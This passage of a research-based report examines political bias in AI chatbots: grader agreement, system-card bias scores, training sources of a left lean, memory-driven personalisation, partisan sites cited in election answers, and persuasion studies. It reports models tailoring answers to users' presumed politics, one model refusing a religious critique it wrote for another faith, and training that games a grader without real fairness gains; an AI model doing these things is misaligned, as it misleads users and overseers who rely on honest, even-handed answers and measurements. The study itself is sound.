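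Claude graded Claude's replies in Anthropic's main analysis, and GPT-5 thinking graded replies from the GPT-5 models, including its own. A grader may favour text that resembles what it would have written. A political lean in the grader makes this problem worse, because a model that treats "reproductive rights" as ordinary vocabulary will probably not detect that another model's use of the phrase favours one side.

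Anthropic's results show no crude favouritism, since its grader placed Gemini and Grok slightly above both Claude models. When Anthropic repeated part of the analysis with other graders, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 on whether a pair was even-handed 92% of the time, and with Claude Opus 4.1 94% of the time. In a similar exercise with human graders, agreement was 85%.

These percentages are less impressive than they look, because graders would often agree by chance when most pairs pass. The six models' average score was about 90%, and two graders who each passed 90% of pairs at random would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of them. Agreement of 92% is better than that, but it removes only a little over half of the disagreement that random grading would produce. Anthropic does not give the human graders' pass rate, but if it was also about 90%, their agreement would be barely better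 than chance.

Anthropic also checked whether different graders gave the models similar overall scores. Between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, the correlation was 0.86 for even-handedness, 0.76 for opposing perspectives and 0.82 for refusals, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The two Claude graders agreed more closely, with a correlation above 0.99 for even-handedness. This may reflect habits of judgment that related models share, so the comparison with GPT-5, a rival's model, is more informative.

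As graders, Claude and GPT-5 disagreed most over Llama 4. According to the appendix to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude*, which covers a sample of 250 prompts, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of responses in which one sounded helpful but only said that the issue was complex and that people disagree. It also passed some pairs in which one side got noticeably better arguments. Claude failed such pairs. Claude seems to have been right, at least by Anthropic's definition, since giving one side a vague paragraph and the other a real essay is not equal treatment. Llama's score of 66% therefore depends heavily on which model does the grading.

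Using a rival's model as a grader is a good way to check whether a company's model favours itself. It is less useful for detecting shared political leanings, because outside tests have found that Claude and GPT models both tend to lean left, and two such graders may agree because they overlook the same things. Anthropic also wrote the instructions for both graders. OpenAI refined its grader by comparing the grader's scores with reference answers that OpenAI also wrote, and it reports no cross-check with another company's model.

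Human disagreement may also be more useful than the comparison with 85% suggests. Democrats and Republicans often judge the same answer differently, so some of the inconsistency among human graders could reflect real political disagreement. This disagreement doesn't show up when a consistent model grader gives a single verdict. Developers could measure how much is missed by having people from both parties grade a few hundred of the same pairs and comparing each party's verdicts with the model's.

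Using a test to improve models creates a further problem. OpenAI built its evaluation "to test and train" its models, and a model trained against a grader can learn to score well without becoming fairer in ways the grader does not measure. OpenAI guards against this for some other kinds of behaviour. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) identifies tests, built only after training had ended, that check whether the model respects restrictions. A fall in measured bias would be more convincing if it were measured with political questions written after training and kept out of it.

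### Results for newer models

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, again reports scores on the company's paired prompts, both with and without a system prompt. Without one, Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3% for even-handedness, compared with 94.9% for Mythos 5. In a set of 1,350 pairs, that is a fall from about 69 failures to 23. Refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%.

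Most of the improvement came from requests for funny stories that argue a political position and requests to convince the user of something. A model can easily treat the two sides differently on these tasks, by making better jokes about one party or by declining to argue for the other's view. Scores without a system prompt are especially relevant to businesses that build their own apps on the model, because those apps do not use the system prompt from Anthropic's app. With that prompt, Fable 5.1 performed about as well as other recent Claude models.

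A model that passes more than 98% of pairs has almost no room left to improve on this test. Claude's score is good evidence that, as judged by a Claude grader, it now gives both American political camps similar help with single requests. But the test can no longer show much about how good models differ, and harder pairs or longer conversations would be more informative.

Scores from different system cards are not strictly comparable either. For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic changed how the test handles responses in unusual formats, such as separate documents, and the scores of older models shifted slightly. Sonnet 5 was within about a percentage point of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 on even-handedness, but it presented opposing perspectives nearly twice as often as Sonnet 4.6. It refused 4.7% of requests, the lowest rate of the three. All three were more even-handed when they reasoned at length before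 answering, whereas Anthropic had found no significant benefit from this in 2025.

OpenAI's October 2025 scores are for models that have since been replaced. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) announced that versions of GPT-5.6 would replace GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT, with a new default for free users. Those users cannot infer how their current model behaves from a 30% reduction between GPT-4o or o3 and GPT-5.

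xAI has used a test that resembles Anthropic's but asks about facts. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) describes mirrored questions such as whether conservatives are more violent than liberals and whether liberals are more violent than conservatives. Even if Grok gives the same facts both times, it may be more forceful, hedge less or use stronger moral language in one reply. A model compares the two replies and scores the pair 0 for no bias, 0.5 for some bias or 1 for significant bias.

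Grok 4 averaged 0.36 after xAI added instructions to the system prompt that reduced the bias. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), published a month later, reports averages for that smaller model of 0.79 with reasoning and 0.89 without. These are very poor scores. Since no pair can score more than 1, an average of 0.79 means the model showed significant bias on at least 58% of pairs, and an average of 0.89 means at least 78%. xAI deserves some credit for publishing the scores.

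By contrast, Grok 4 scored 96% on Anthropic's test. A model can apparently write equally good essays for two sides and still change its tone when a factual question is reversed. Answers to the mirrored questions are also hard to grade. If one group really is more violent, an accurate model should answer yes to one question and no to the other, and the grader has to distinguish that difference from a difference in sympathy.

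xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) has no score for political bias. The closest result concerns flattery. xAI took questions from real conversations, such as what Grok thinks of UFO sightings, and added opposite beliefs on the user's part. Grok's replies differed substantially in 35% of these pairs, almost the same as the 36% for Grok 4. If political beliefs have a similar effect, two users who disagree about abortion will often get different answers from the same model. The contents list of xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* includes a section on "Epistemic Bias".

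## Where the lean comes from in training

Most outside tests find that models lean left by default, although developers seldom say they want this. Removing the lean requires knowing which stage of training produces it, because a company can rewrite its instructions to raters in a week but can't easily replace trillions of words of source text. The four main explanations make different predictions.

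| Explanation | What should happen if it is right |
|---|---|
| The source text leans left. | Models trained on different text should lean differently, even if their later training is the same. |
| Human raters prefer left-leaning answers. | Ratings from conservatives should produce a more conservative model. |
| Developers tune models to lean left. | The lean should differ between companies and change when a company changes its goals. |
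| On some issues, accurate statements sit closer to the left. | The lean should appear on questions of fact, disappear on questions of values, and reverse where the facts suit the right. |

More than one of these can be true, since each stage of training starts from the model that the previous stage produced.

### Political text in the training data

In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) studied three models whose training text is public: OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia. They took between 145,000 and 474,000 English documents from each of six datasets and had two AI models label every document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Most of the neutral documents had nothing to do with politics. The last column shows how closely the positions in each dataset matched those of the model trained on it.

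| Dataset | Use | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left documents per right document | Correlation with the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Pretraining, OLMo 3 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 | 0.92 |
| Dolmino 3 | Late pretraining, OLMo 3 | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 | 0.91 |
| RefinedWeb | Pretraining, Falcon 2 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 | 0.88 |
| The Pile | Pretraining, Pythia | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 | 0.66 (not significant) |
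| SFT mix | Sample conversations, OLMo 3 | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 | 0.96 |
| DPO mix | Pairs of better and worse answers, OLMo 3 | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 | 0.93 |

The post-training datasets contain less political text than the pretraining ones, but what they contain is more lopsided.

In a test on news articles that people had already rated, the labelling models correctly labelled 59% of the left-leaning articles and 75% of the right-leaning ones, so they may undercount left-leaning documents. They also labelled 14% of the neutral articles as partisan. Because more than nine in ten documents are neutral, even a low rate of such errors could produce a large share of the partisan labels. A separate count based only on which news outlets the text came from also found more left-leaning than right-leaning news in the three pretraining datasets it covered.

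To compare the text with the models, Ceron and colleagues used eight policy issues, such as migration and the welfare state. For each issue they calculated

stance of the text = (S − O) / (S + O),

where S is the number of documents that support the policy and O the number that oppose it. If 300 documents support a larger welfare state and 100 oppose it, the stance is +0.5. For the models, they used 239 statements from European voting-advice tools and collected 2,160 answers to each, varying the wording. The average correlation between text and model was 0.88.

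### Why the correlation does not settle the cause

Ceron and colleagues caution that their correlations don't show that changing the text would change the model. Each correlation rests on only eight points, one per issue. The left generally favors about half of the issues, such as environmental protection, and opposes the others, such as restricting migration. Any two left-leaning sources will tend to support the first group and oppose the second, so their scores will correlate strongly even if neither source influenced the other.

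The pretraining datasets also resemble one another, with an average correlation of 0.96. If that figure holds for the text behind Falcon and OLMo, then Falcon's stances must correlate at 0.71 or more with OLMo's text, which Falcon's developers did not use. Correlation also doesn't measure how strong the stances are. If a model had the same pattern of stances as its training text, but each was half as strong, the correlation would still be 1.

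In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran something close to an experiment in which only the training text changes. They gave Llama 2, a Meta model trained on little Chinese text, additional pretraining on one of three collections: news articles scripted by the Chinese government, other state-controlled news on similar topics and dates, or a random sample of Chinese web text. They then gave each version the same English-language post-training and asked it about Chinese politics.

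All three collections made the answers more favourable to China's government, and the scripted articles had the largest effect. After training on 6,400 of them, the model gave a more favourable answer than the original almost 80% of the time when asked in Chinese. The original model answered yes when asked whether China is an autocracy, but the one trained on scripted articles rejected the claim and referred to a "people's democracy".

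This is good evidence that source text can cause a lean and that the lean can survive post-training. The experiment probably exaggerates the effect on a commercial model, because the added articles came last and the training data contained little other Chinese text. It also concerns attitudes to one government, so it can't show how much of the left lean on taxes or abortion comes from source text.

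### The same model before and after post-training

If source text fully explained the lean, models should lean as much before post-training as after it. Researchers disagree about whether they do. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024) cites Santurkar and colleagues' finding that models started further right and moved left during post-training. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Faulborn and colleagues that found models were often fairly neutral before post-training. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) found that models' policy recommendations already leaned left before post-training, though usually less than afterwards. OLMo 3 also leaned left at every stage.

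Part of the disagreement may arise because a model that has had only pretraining is difficult to question. It often fails to answer in the required format, and partly random answers will average out near the centre.

Clear left-leaning and right-leaning answers can also average out to a moderate score, even though neither kind is neutral. Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, gave 84 unfinished sentences to Llama 3.1 8B before and after post-training. Before post-training, the model continued "Abortion access in America should be" with "a right, not a privilege", but wrote that Medicare for All would "be a disaster for the American people". After post-training, it called abortion "a complex and sensitive topic" and listed arguments on each side.

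Tam found no partisan stance in the finished model's text and suggests that the left lean in other studies may come from questionnaires that force a choice. That may be true of this small model, but it can't be the whole explanation, because audits have also found one-sided text in essays and open answers, which don't force a choice.

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, tested Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models repeatedly during post-training with 550 questions on 11 topics. They found that training on sample conversations changed the models' stances more than any other part of post-training, often very early on. When they trained a small Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real users' conversations with an earlier chatbot, the probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 38 percentage points. When they used Alpaca, a set of tasks and answers written by AI, neutrality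 hardly changed and support for immigration rose by 15 points. Developers use both collections to teach models to follow instructions, so a developer could change a model's politics without meaning to.

Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, found that post-training also matters for attitudes to countries. They made seven models choose between countries in English, French and Chinese, both before and after this stage. After post-training, six had shifted towards the developer's own country or region, and the French model Mistral favoured France only when the questions were in French. The paper's title claims too much, however, because post-training also uses data, including sample conversations, so the comparison doesn't show that human raters caused the shift.

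### Reward models

People can't rate every answer that a model produces during reinforcement learning. Developers therefore often train a reward model, a second model that learns from human ratings to give any answer a score. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the result that training on these scores approximates:

p_new(y|x) = p_old(y|x) × exp(β × r(x, y)) / Z

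where

- p_old(y|x) and p_new(y|x) are the probabilities of answer y to question x before and after this training;
- r(x, y) is the reward model's score for the answer;
- β sets how strongly training follows the scores;
- Z keeps the probabilities adding up to 1.

Suppose a model argues for legal abortion in 60% of its answers and against it in 40%, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. If the reward model scores the supportive answers higher, and β times the difference in scores is 1, the odds grow by a factor of e (about 2.7) to 4.1 to 1, and the supportive share rises to 80%. A model that started at 50% would end at 73%. The tilt from earlier training and the tilt in the reward model therefore multiply, and fixing only one leaves the other in place.

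Fulay and colleagues measured the political lean of reward models with a dataset called TwinViews-13k. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo write 13,855 pairs of statements, one left-leaning and one right-leaning, on the same topic and as similar as possible in style and length. An invented example is "The state should raise the minimum wage so that workers can live on it," paired with "The state should leave wages alone so that small firms can keep hiring." A reward model leans left on this test if it gives the left-leaning statements higher scores on average. Three public reward models, trained on ordinary human preferences, all leaned left.

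The researchers then trained their own reward models to prefer true statements to false ones. They used four datasets: science questions, claims based on Wikipedia, questions designed to elicit false answers, and simple facts and falsehoods written by AI. They used each dataset with three sizes of Pythia, and in 11 of the 12 combinations the reward models scored left-leaning statements higher.

Political examples in the training data don't explain this, because they made up about 2% of one dataset and less than 1% of the others, and the researchers removed the ones they found. To test whether style was responsible, they trained a very simple model that uses only short sequences of words. It reproduced the pattern for the AI-written facts but not for the other three datasets.

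This is an early finding from small models, the largest with 6.9 billion parameters, and Fulay and colleagues left the cause open. Christian and colleagues later found a likely cause. A reward model usually starts as a copy of a language model, so it can inherit that model's tendencies. When Christian and colleagues trained reward models on identical preferences, those built on Llama ranked words such as "freedom" and "success" higher than those built on Google's Gemma, which favoured "love" and "friends". Training on about 100,000 comparisons largely closed this gap, but a gap between Qwen and the other two remained. The study didn't measure left and right, so inheritance is a plausible but unproven explanation for the political lean.

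### Raters and deliberate tuning

Raters who are more left-wing than the public can give a model a strong lean, but only if they are choosing between answers that differ politically. Bhatia and colleagues found that in two popular sets of ratings, the preferred and rejected answers usually took similar stances and differed in tone or length. Training on one of these sets moved a model's stances on abortion by at most 13 points, though it moved some stances on climate change by up to 27. The team then built a set in which the two answers to each prompt took opposite stances. When the supportive answer was always marked as better, one training method raised a model's support for immigration by 53 points. Companies rarely publish their ratings, so outsiders can't check how often raters choose between politically different answers.

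*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing the effect of raters' politics. The researchers collected ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany and trained separate models on liberals' and conservatives' ratings. The models trained on liberals' ratings did 5 percentage points better on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' ratings. All the prompts concerned gender, and the researchers didn't measure positions on policy, so the prediction that conservative raters would produce a more conservative model remains largely untested.

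Deliberate tuning does happen. Waight and colleagues note that xAI acknowledged a change that had steered Grok towards a particular political topic. But several rival companies probably didn't all aim for the left lean that most models share. In 2025 Meta said that leading models "historically have leaned left" on debated topics and that it wanted to remove the bias. Deliberate tuning better explains differences between models, such as Grok's more conservative texts in Sweden, than it explains the shared lean.

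### Accurate answers and false balance

Developers might also produce a left lean by pursuing goals that don't sound political. Hagendorff (2025), in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, argues roughly as follows:

1. Developers train models to be harmless and honest.
2. Avoiding harm, as developers understand it, favours inclusion and fairness, which the left stresses more than authority, loyalty or tradition.
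3. Honesty means accepting expert consensus, including on climate change and vaccines, where denial is more common on the far right.
4. So a harmless and honest model must lean left.

The premise about honesty holds for settled facts. A model that presents human-caused climate change as an open question creates a false balance. Journalists often make this mistake while trying to be fair, according to *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026). Wikipedia's neutrality policy, quoted in *Improving Neutral Point-of-View Generation with Data- and Parameter-Efficient RL* (2025), tells editors to avoid "a false impression of parity". A test that counts the correct answer on climate science as left-wing therefore penalises accuracy.

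But agreeing on the facts doesn't settle policy. People who accept climate science still disagree about whether to tax carbon, build nuclear plants or spend money on flood defences, and about how much to sacrifice for people who aren't born yet. A model can describe those disagreements honestly without taking a side. Some facts are also awkward for the left. For example, nuclear power has caused far fewer deaths than coal per unit of electricity, which doesn't suit many Green parties.

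An instruction to avoid harm doesn't favor a political side by itself. Someone who thinks a fetus has a full claim to life regards abortion as one of the gravest harms, so the instruction supports a ban if the fetus counts and opposes one if it doesn't. Hagendorff is right that developers' rules about harm can carry a contested view, but the lean then comes from choices that developers could make differently, so the word "must" in Hagendorff's conclusion is too strong.

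Hagendorff also cites the finding by Fulay and colleagues and suggests that truthful models move left because they accept the scientific consensus. The results by topic fit this explanation poorly. The reward models trained on truth did favour the left on climate and renewable energy, but in the study's regression they favoured it most on labour unions, by about 0.23 points of reward. They favoured the right by about 0.15 on the death penalty and slightly on taxes. Science cannot establish whether unions deserve more power or whether executing a murderer is just. So training for "truth" can produce a lean that does not come from the facts. The models may have learned to reward something that often accompanies true statements, such as an academic tone, or they may have kept preferences from pretraining.

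Researchers could help separate these possibilities by training the same models on the same data with the labels reversed, so that false statements earned the higher score. If the left lean remained, it would probably come from pretraining. If it turned into a right lean, the cause would be something associated with truth in those datasets, though not necessarily the facts themselves.

To avoid both false balance and unwanted verdicts, a model has to treat different kinds of question differently. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) describes editorial standards, drawn from interviews with senior experts, that deal separately with factual questions, loaded questions and questions about what somebody "should" do. Under these standards, treating a weakly supported claim as equal to a strongly supported one is a failure. Some evidence also suggests that models can hold to the facts under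 pressure. In *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026), when users expressed scepticism about science, none of three models moved towards false balance, and Llama asserted the consensus almost three times as often.

### Whether a model moved to the centre is neutral

Developers can shift a model's political lean on purpose. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* reports that "Rightwing GPT" and "Leftwing GPT", each tuned to favor one side, mostly recommend that side's policies. Training can also change a model's political answers unintentionally. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) trained one version of a model to prefer coastal American sports teams and another to prefer Southern ones. Both versions' political answers changed substantially, but usually in similar ways and without a clear liberal or conservative direction.

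Instructing a model takes less work than training it, and a different prompt removed nearly all of the gap in approval for GPT-5.4. But *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues, 2025) found that simple instructions to be unbiased had little effect on models' preference for particular countries' versions of disputed historical events.

In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Qwen 3 for political balance. One example of imbalance they give is that GPT-5.5 wrote a long critique of Christianity but declined to write the same attack on Islam. They used about 500 prompts to train balanced framing and about 500 to train helpfulness. On the framing prompts, Gemini 3.1 Pro rated each answer from 1 to 5 by where it fell between a left-leaning and a right-leaning example, and answers rated 3 earned the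 highest reward. They multiplied this reward by a helpfulness score so that the model couldn't succeed by saying nothing.

With GPT-5.5 as the judge, the model's score for treating matched topics with similar rhetoric rose from 20.9% to 61.5%. The best commercial model tested, Grok 4.1 Fast, scored 47.4%. The helpfulness score rose from 51.6% to 95.1%, but this score averages separate answers and doesn't compare the two sides. A model that fully helped one side and half helped the other would score 75%, and so would a model that gave both sides the same mix of full and partial help.

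The method also depends on where the examples fall on the political spectrum. Gemini wrote both, and if its left-leaning example was bold and its right-leaning one timid, their midpoint would be to the left of the midpoint between the two camps' actual views. This is Iwasa's problem with the middle again, and a developer could overlook it because the middle is expressed as a number.

Suppose a model always says abortion should be legal, and its developer wants its average score for political lean to be zero. The developer could train it to recommend a twelve-week limit, to say yes to half of its users and no to the other half, or to set out the main positions without a verdict. All three could produce the same score, but the twelve-week limit is another position, and only the reply without a verdict has a good claim to being procedurally neutral. Someone has to read the answers to find out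 which one the training produced.

Tam questions whether a model that writes balanced answers has changed internally. Using 190,491 tweets by members of Congress, Tam found a direction in Llama's internal activity that separates Republican text from Democratic text. On the 84 prompts, the model's activity varied much less along this direction after post-training, with a range of 0.40 instead of 1.75, though the two ranges aren't strictly comparable because Tam derived the direction from the post-trained model. Artificially strengthening features linked to progressive advocacy or attacks on Joe Biden made the model write partisan text before post-training, but its text stayed balanced afterward. In earlier work, however, strengthening the whole partisan direction had made the post-trained model partisan too, so Tam calls its neutrality "functional, not structural".

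Structural neutrality would be a strange goal. A model with no internal trace of the difference between the parties couldn't explain what they disagree about or write a speech for either, just as a civil servant who serves both parties has to know what each believes. Tam's better point is that balanced behaviour may be fragile, because clues about the user could bring the partisanship back. Törnberg and Schimmel's experiment makes this a practical concern. Models moved about eight times as far to the right for a self-described conservative as they moved to the left for a progressive, and those that started furthest left tended to move furthest. Some of that may be because they had more room to move right. Even so, a developer who has brought a model's score to zero with anonymous questions should ask them again as a conservative and as a progressive, since the model can still answer each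 of them differently.

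## What happens in real use, and whether defaults change minds

Chatbots usually have some information about their regular users. ChatGPT has a memory feature that summarizes a user's earlier conversations and adds the summary to later ones, even if the user never asked it to remember anything. A nurse who has complained about hospital budgets and a rancher who has asked about grazing rights can therefore type the same question about a Senate race and get different answers, even though neither gave the model any instructions.

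### The same questions from 160 accounts

The Algorithms+Elections Project at Princeton measured this effect in the last days before the November 2026 US midterms. It recruited 160 ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, which all had competitive Senate races. The participants described their politics to the researchers, who did not share this with ChatGPT. They also installed a browser extension that sent political questions through their own accounts. Some questions were about candidates' positions, the current administration or local election news. Others asked for advice, such as whom to vote for in Texas if the cost of living matters most.

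The extension sent each question four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. ChatGPT's answers to the same question vary, so the researchers needed the repeats to tell the effect of memory from ordinary variation. Two AI models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, scored every answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side), with no indication of whether memory had been on.

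Turning memory on moved answers towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations, or a little under 0.1 points on the judges' scale, which spans six points. If the shift is equally large for both parties, memory makes the answers a Democrat and a Republican get to the same question differ by less than 0.2 points. The difference seems to come from what the answers emphasised, since their tone and sources hardly changed. In 576 answers to requests for voting advice, the judges found only two outright recommendations.

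The figures are preliminary and the effect is small, but they mean that, strictly speaking, ChatGPT has no single default. Each account gets a slightly different one, and an auditor with a fresh account sees only one of them. This falls slightly short of uniform neutrality and of OpenAI's own rule against guessing which perspective a user wants to hear.

Any lean in the judges should affect both settings alike. But the audit may understate personalisation, since a chatbot can often see a user's full name and approximate location even with memory off. Memory seems to have shifted answers much less than announcing a party did in Törnberg and Schimmel's experiment, presumably because old conversations about work and family give weaker clues to a user's politics.

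Sarah Cen, who worked on an MIT study of 16 million chatbot answers about an election, suggests that developers start with a fairly generic answer and let the user's follow-up questions shape the rest (Fortune, 2025). Everyone would then get the same default, and answers would depart from it only in response to what the user asked.

### Replaying real conversations

Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, used 1,019 political conversations between users and GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, instead of writing their own questions as the Princeton researchers did. They sent each user's first real question to five newer models and had three AI judges label all the answers, including the original ones, as liberal, conservative or neutral. All three judges gave valid labels for 883 conversations.

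| Model | Conservative | Neutral | Liberal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 (original answers) | 6.5% | 80.8% | 12.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.8% | 79.6% | 17.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 4.1% | 79.4% | 16.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.9% | 76.2% | 20.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 13.4% | 66.2% | 20.4% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 6.0% | 64.4% | 29.6% |

Every model leaned liberal on balance, but most of its answers were neutral. These results are milder than those of the *Washington Post*'s audit. People ask chatbots about historical events and foreign wars as well as wealth taxes, so an audit of the most divisive questions will exaggerate how often users get a slanted answer. It may still be right about the answers they get to divisive questions.

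Grok's balance between liberal and conservative answers was close to that of the old GPT models, but Grok gave many answers on each side. It leaned conservative on war and military topics and liberal on criminal justice.

The labels are rough. Agreement between pairs of judges averaged 0.38, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. All three judges also came from companies whose models were in the comparison.

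### Partisan pages in search-based answers

A model's training ends well before polling day, so a chatbot has to search the web for current information about an election. The slant of its answer then depends partly on the pages it finds. OpenAI's test of political bias excludes answers that use web search.

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, examined 168 election answers from seven chatbots and published the results in Politico in September 2026. According to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026), 48.2% of the answers cited at least one partisan site designed to look like a local newspaper, and only one identified such a site as partisan. Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026) quotes the Politico article's complaint that voters get "partisan talking points in the guise of neutral news summaries". NewsGuard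 has an interest in finding this problem because it sells labels that would help with it. The 48.2% figure also includes any answer that cited such a site, so an answer that took only a debate date from the site would count as much as one that copied its praise for a candidate.

*Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026) describes a case in which the praise did get through. NPR asked ChatGPT which House candidates in Michigan's 4th district care about affordability. At the top of its answer, ChatGPT credited the Democrat, Sean McCann, with the most detailed published plan and cited a site called the Kalamazoo Beacon. The Beacon has published 16 stories, all about McCann. It is one of ten sites that each promote one Democrat in a competitive House race. NPR could not find out who runs them, and the party's House campaign committee denied involvement.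 Huo notes that Google's products avoided promoting the sites, so developers can apparently do something about them.

Campaigns have noticed that they can influence what chatbots say about candidates. In Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026), Jordan Haines of Run for Something, a liberal-leaning group that encourages people to stand for office, says candidates have "an immense amount of control" over what chatbots say about them. This is a problem for neutrality of procedure because a model could apply one rule to both parties, such as citing the page that answers the question most fully, and still favour whichever campaign had written more pages to suit the rule.

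Models also differ widely in which honest sources they cite. Miyazaki and Thompson (2026), in *Inside AI's election news diet*, asked five models about each of the 35 Senate races every day for the 18 days before the election and collected more than 15,750 answers. Most pairs of models shared less than a tenth of their sources, even for the same question on the same day. About a quarter of GPT's citations were to government sites and almost a fifth to candidates' campaign sites. Claude almost never cited either, and more than half of its citations were to news.

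It is hard to call one of these habits more neutral than another. Campaign sites let candidates describe themselves, which is even-handed if both have a good site and misleading if both exaggerate. News reports add scrutiny, but also any slant the outlet has. Sources are also selected partly for non-political reasons. IPPR's *Revealed*, an analysis by a British think tank, found that the BBC was missing entirely from ChatGPT's and Gemini's answers to news questions, partly because the rules on access to its content are unclear. A licensing dispute could therefore change an answer's political slant without anyone at the AI company intending it.

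### Chatbots as voting advisers

The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, tested a more direct use, voting advice, shortly before the general election of 29 October 2025. Its *AP warns* (2025) compares four well-known chatbots with Kieskompas and StemWijzer, two Dutch tools that match voters with parties. Whatever the user had asked, the chatbots' first choice in more than 56% of cases was either Geert Wilders's PVV, which Malay Mail (2025) describes as far-right, or the left-wing GroenLinks-PvdA. For one chatbot the figure was above 80%.

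The advice rarely included other parties. University of Amsterdam (2025) reports that D66 and the VVD barely appeared in it, and that the Christian Democrats of the CDA almost never did, even for voters whose positions matched the party's perfectly.

An average left–right score would hide most of this, because advice split between the two ends of the scale averages out near the centre, however unfairly it treats the parties in between. A country with fifteen parties in parliament needs advice that is neutral between parties, which is different from being neutral between left and right. D66 still won the most votes, so the advice evidently did not decide the election, but it could have lost the party some votes.

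A year later, ChatGPT almost never told the Princeton participants how to vote. But McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, found chatbots recommending candidates just before the American midterms.

### Whether an ordinary answer changes anyone's mind

Neutrality of effect depends on whether slanted answers change users' views, and none of these observations shows that they do. In *Hidden Persuaders*, an early test of this, Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024) had 935 registered American voters discuss the presidential candidates with Claude 3, Llama 3 or GPT-4 over five exchanges. The researchers did not ask the models to persuade anyone, but the Democratic candidate's lead among the participants grew from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points. Because this compares the same voters before and after the conversation, some of the change may have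 come from spending several minutes thinking about the election, or from guessing what the researchers hoped to see.

Aldahoul and colleagues ran an experiment that separates a model's default from deliberate persuasion. Each of 1,523 Americans considered four proposals, one each on gun control, immigration, police and taxes. For each proposal, a random draw gave the participant one of these conditions:

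- a three-minute chat with a model under hidden instructions to argue the conservative or the liberal side;
- the same chat with a model that had instructions only to stay on topic and behave naturally;
- a chat with a model under instructions to present both sides;
- no chat.

The participant then supported or opposed the proposal. For the first two conditions, the researchers used the models that had given the most conservative and the most liberal answers to survey questions on that topic. If defaults influence people, the effect should have appeared in these conditions.

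Models left to their default behavior had no detectable effect on people's views. The estimate was −0.2 percentage points, a tiny shift away from the model's measured position. Telling a model to argue a side added 10.6 points. A chat that presented both sides had about the same result as no chat.

Aldahoul and colleagues report that talking to a model moved people by 3.5 points on average, more than typical campaign advertisements do. That average combines steered and unsteered chats, so it depends on how many of each the researchers chose to run and is little evidence of the effect of a model's defaults.

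The null result doesn't rule out a small effect. Converting the study's odds ratios into percentage points, in the same proportion as the paper does for its main results, gives a range of roughly −1.7 to +1.4 points for the unsteered chats. The unsteered models may also have shown too little political lean in the chats to change anyone's mind. The researchers had picked them by their answers to forced-choice questions, which often fail to predict what a model writes freely.

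This may help explain the difference from Potter's result, since a voter asking about two candidates may get more one-sided material than a voter asking about one tax proposal. The earlier study also used models that were two years older, and its result lacks a comparison with people who had no conversation.

A chatbot can influence people's beliefs without trying to. *Just the Facts* (2026) describes an experiment on conspiracy theories in which one version of a chatbot had no instruction to persuade and only supplied relevant facts and counterarguments. Belief fell by about 12 points, not detectably less than with a chatbot that tried to persuade. A chatbot that tried to persuade without evidence reduced belief far less.

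So the content of an answer can matter more than the purpose behind it. With a conspiracy theory, the evidence is on one side, and a model that changed nobody's mind would fail its users, as Stray argued. A default on abortion might be similarly persuasive if it regularly gave the strongest facts for one side and left out the other's. A reply with good facts for each side should push people in both directions, which fits the result for the balanced chats.

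### What models can do when told to persuade

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people. In the three experiments on political attitudes, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a persuader, and rated it again. Conversations with the persuaders in the first experiment lasted about 14 minutes. The control group instead chatted with GPT-4o about a non-political topic.

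| Human persuaders | Shift they caused, compared with control | Additional shift caused by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

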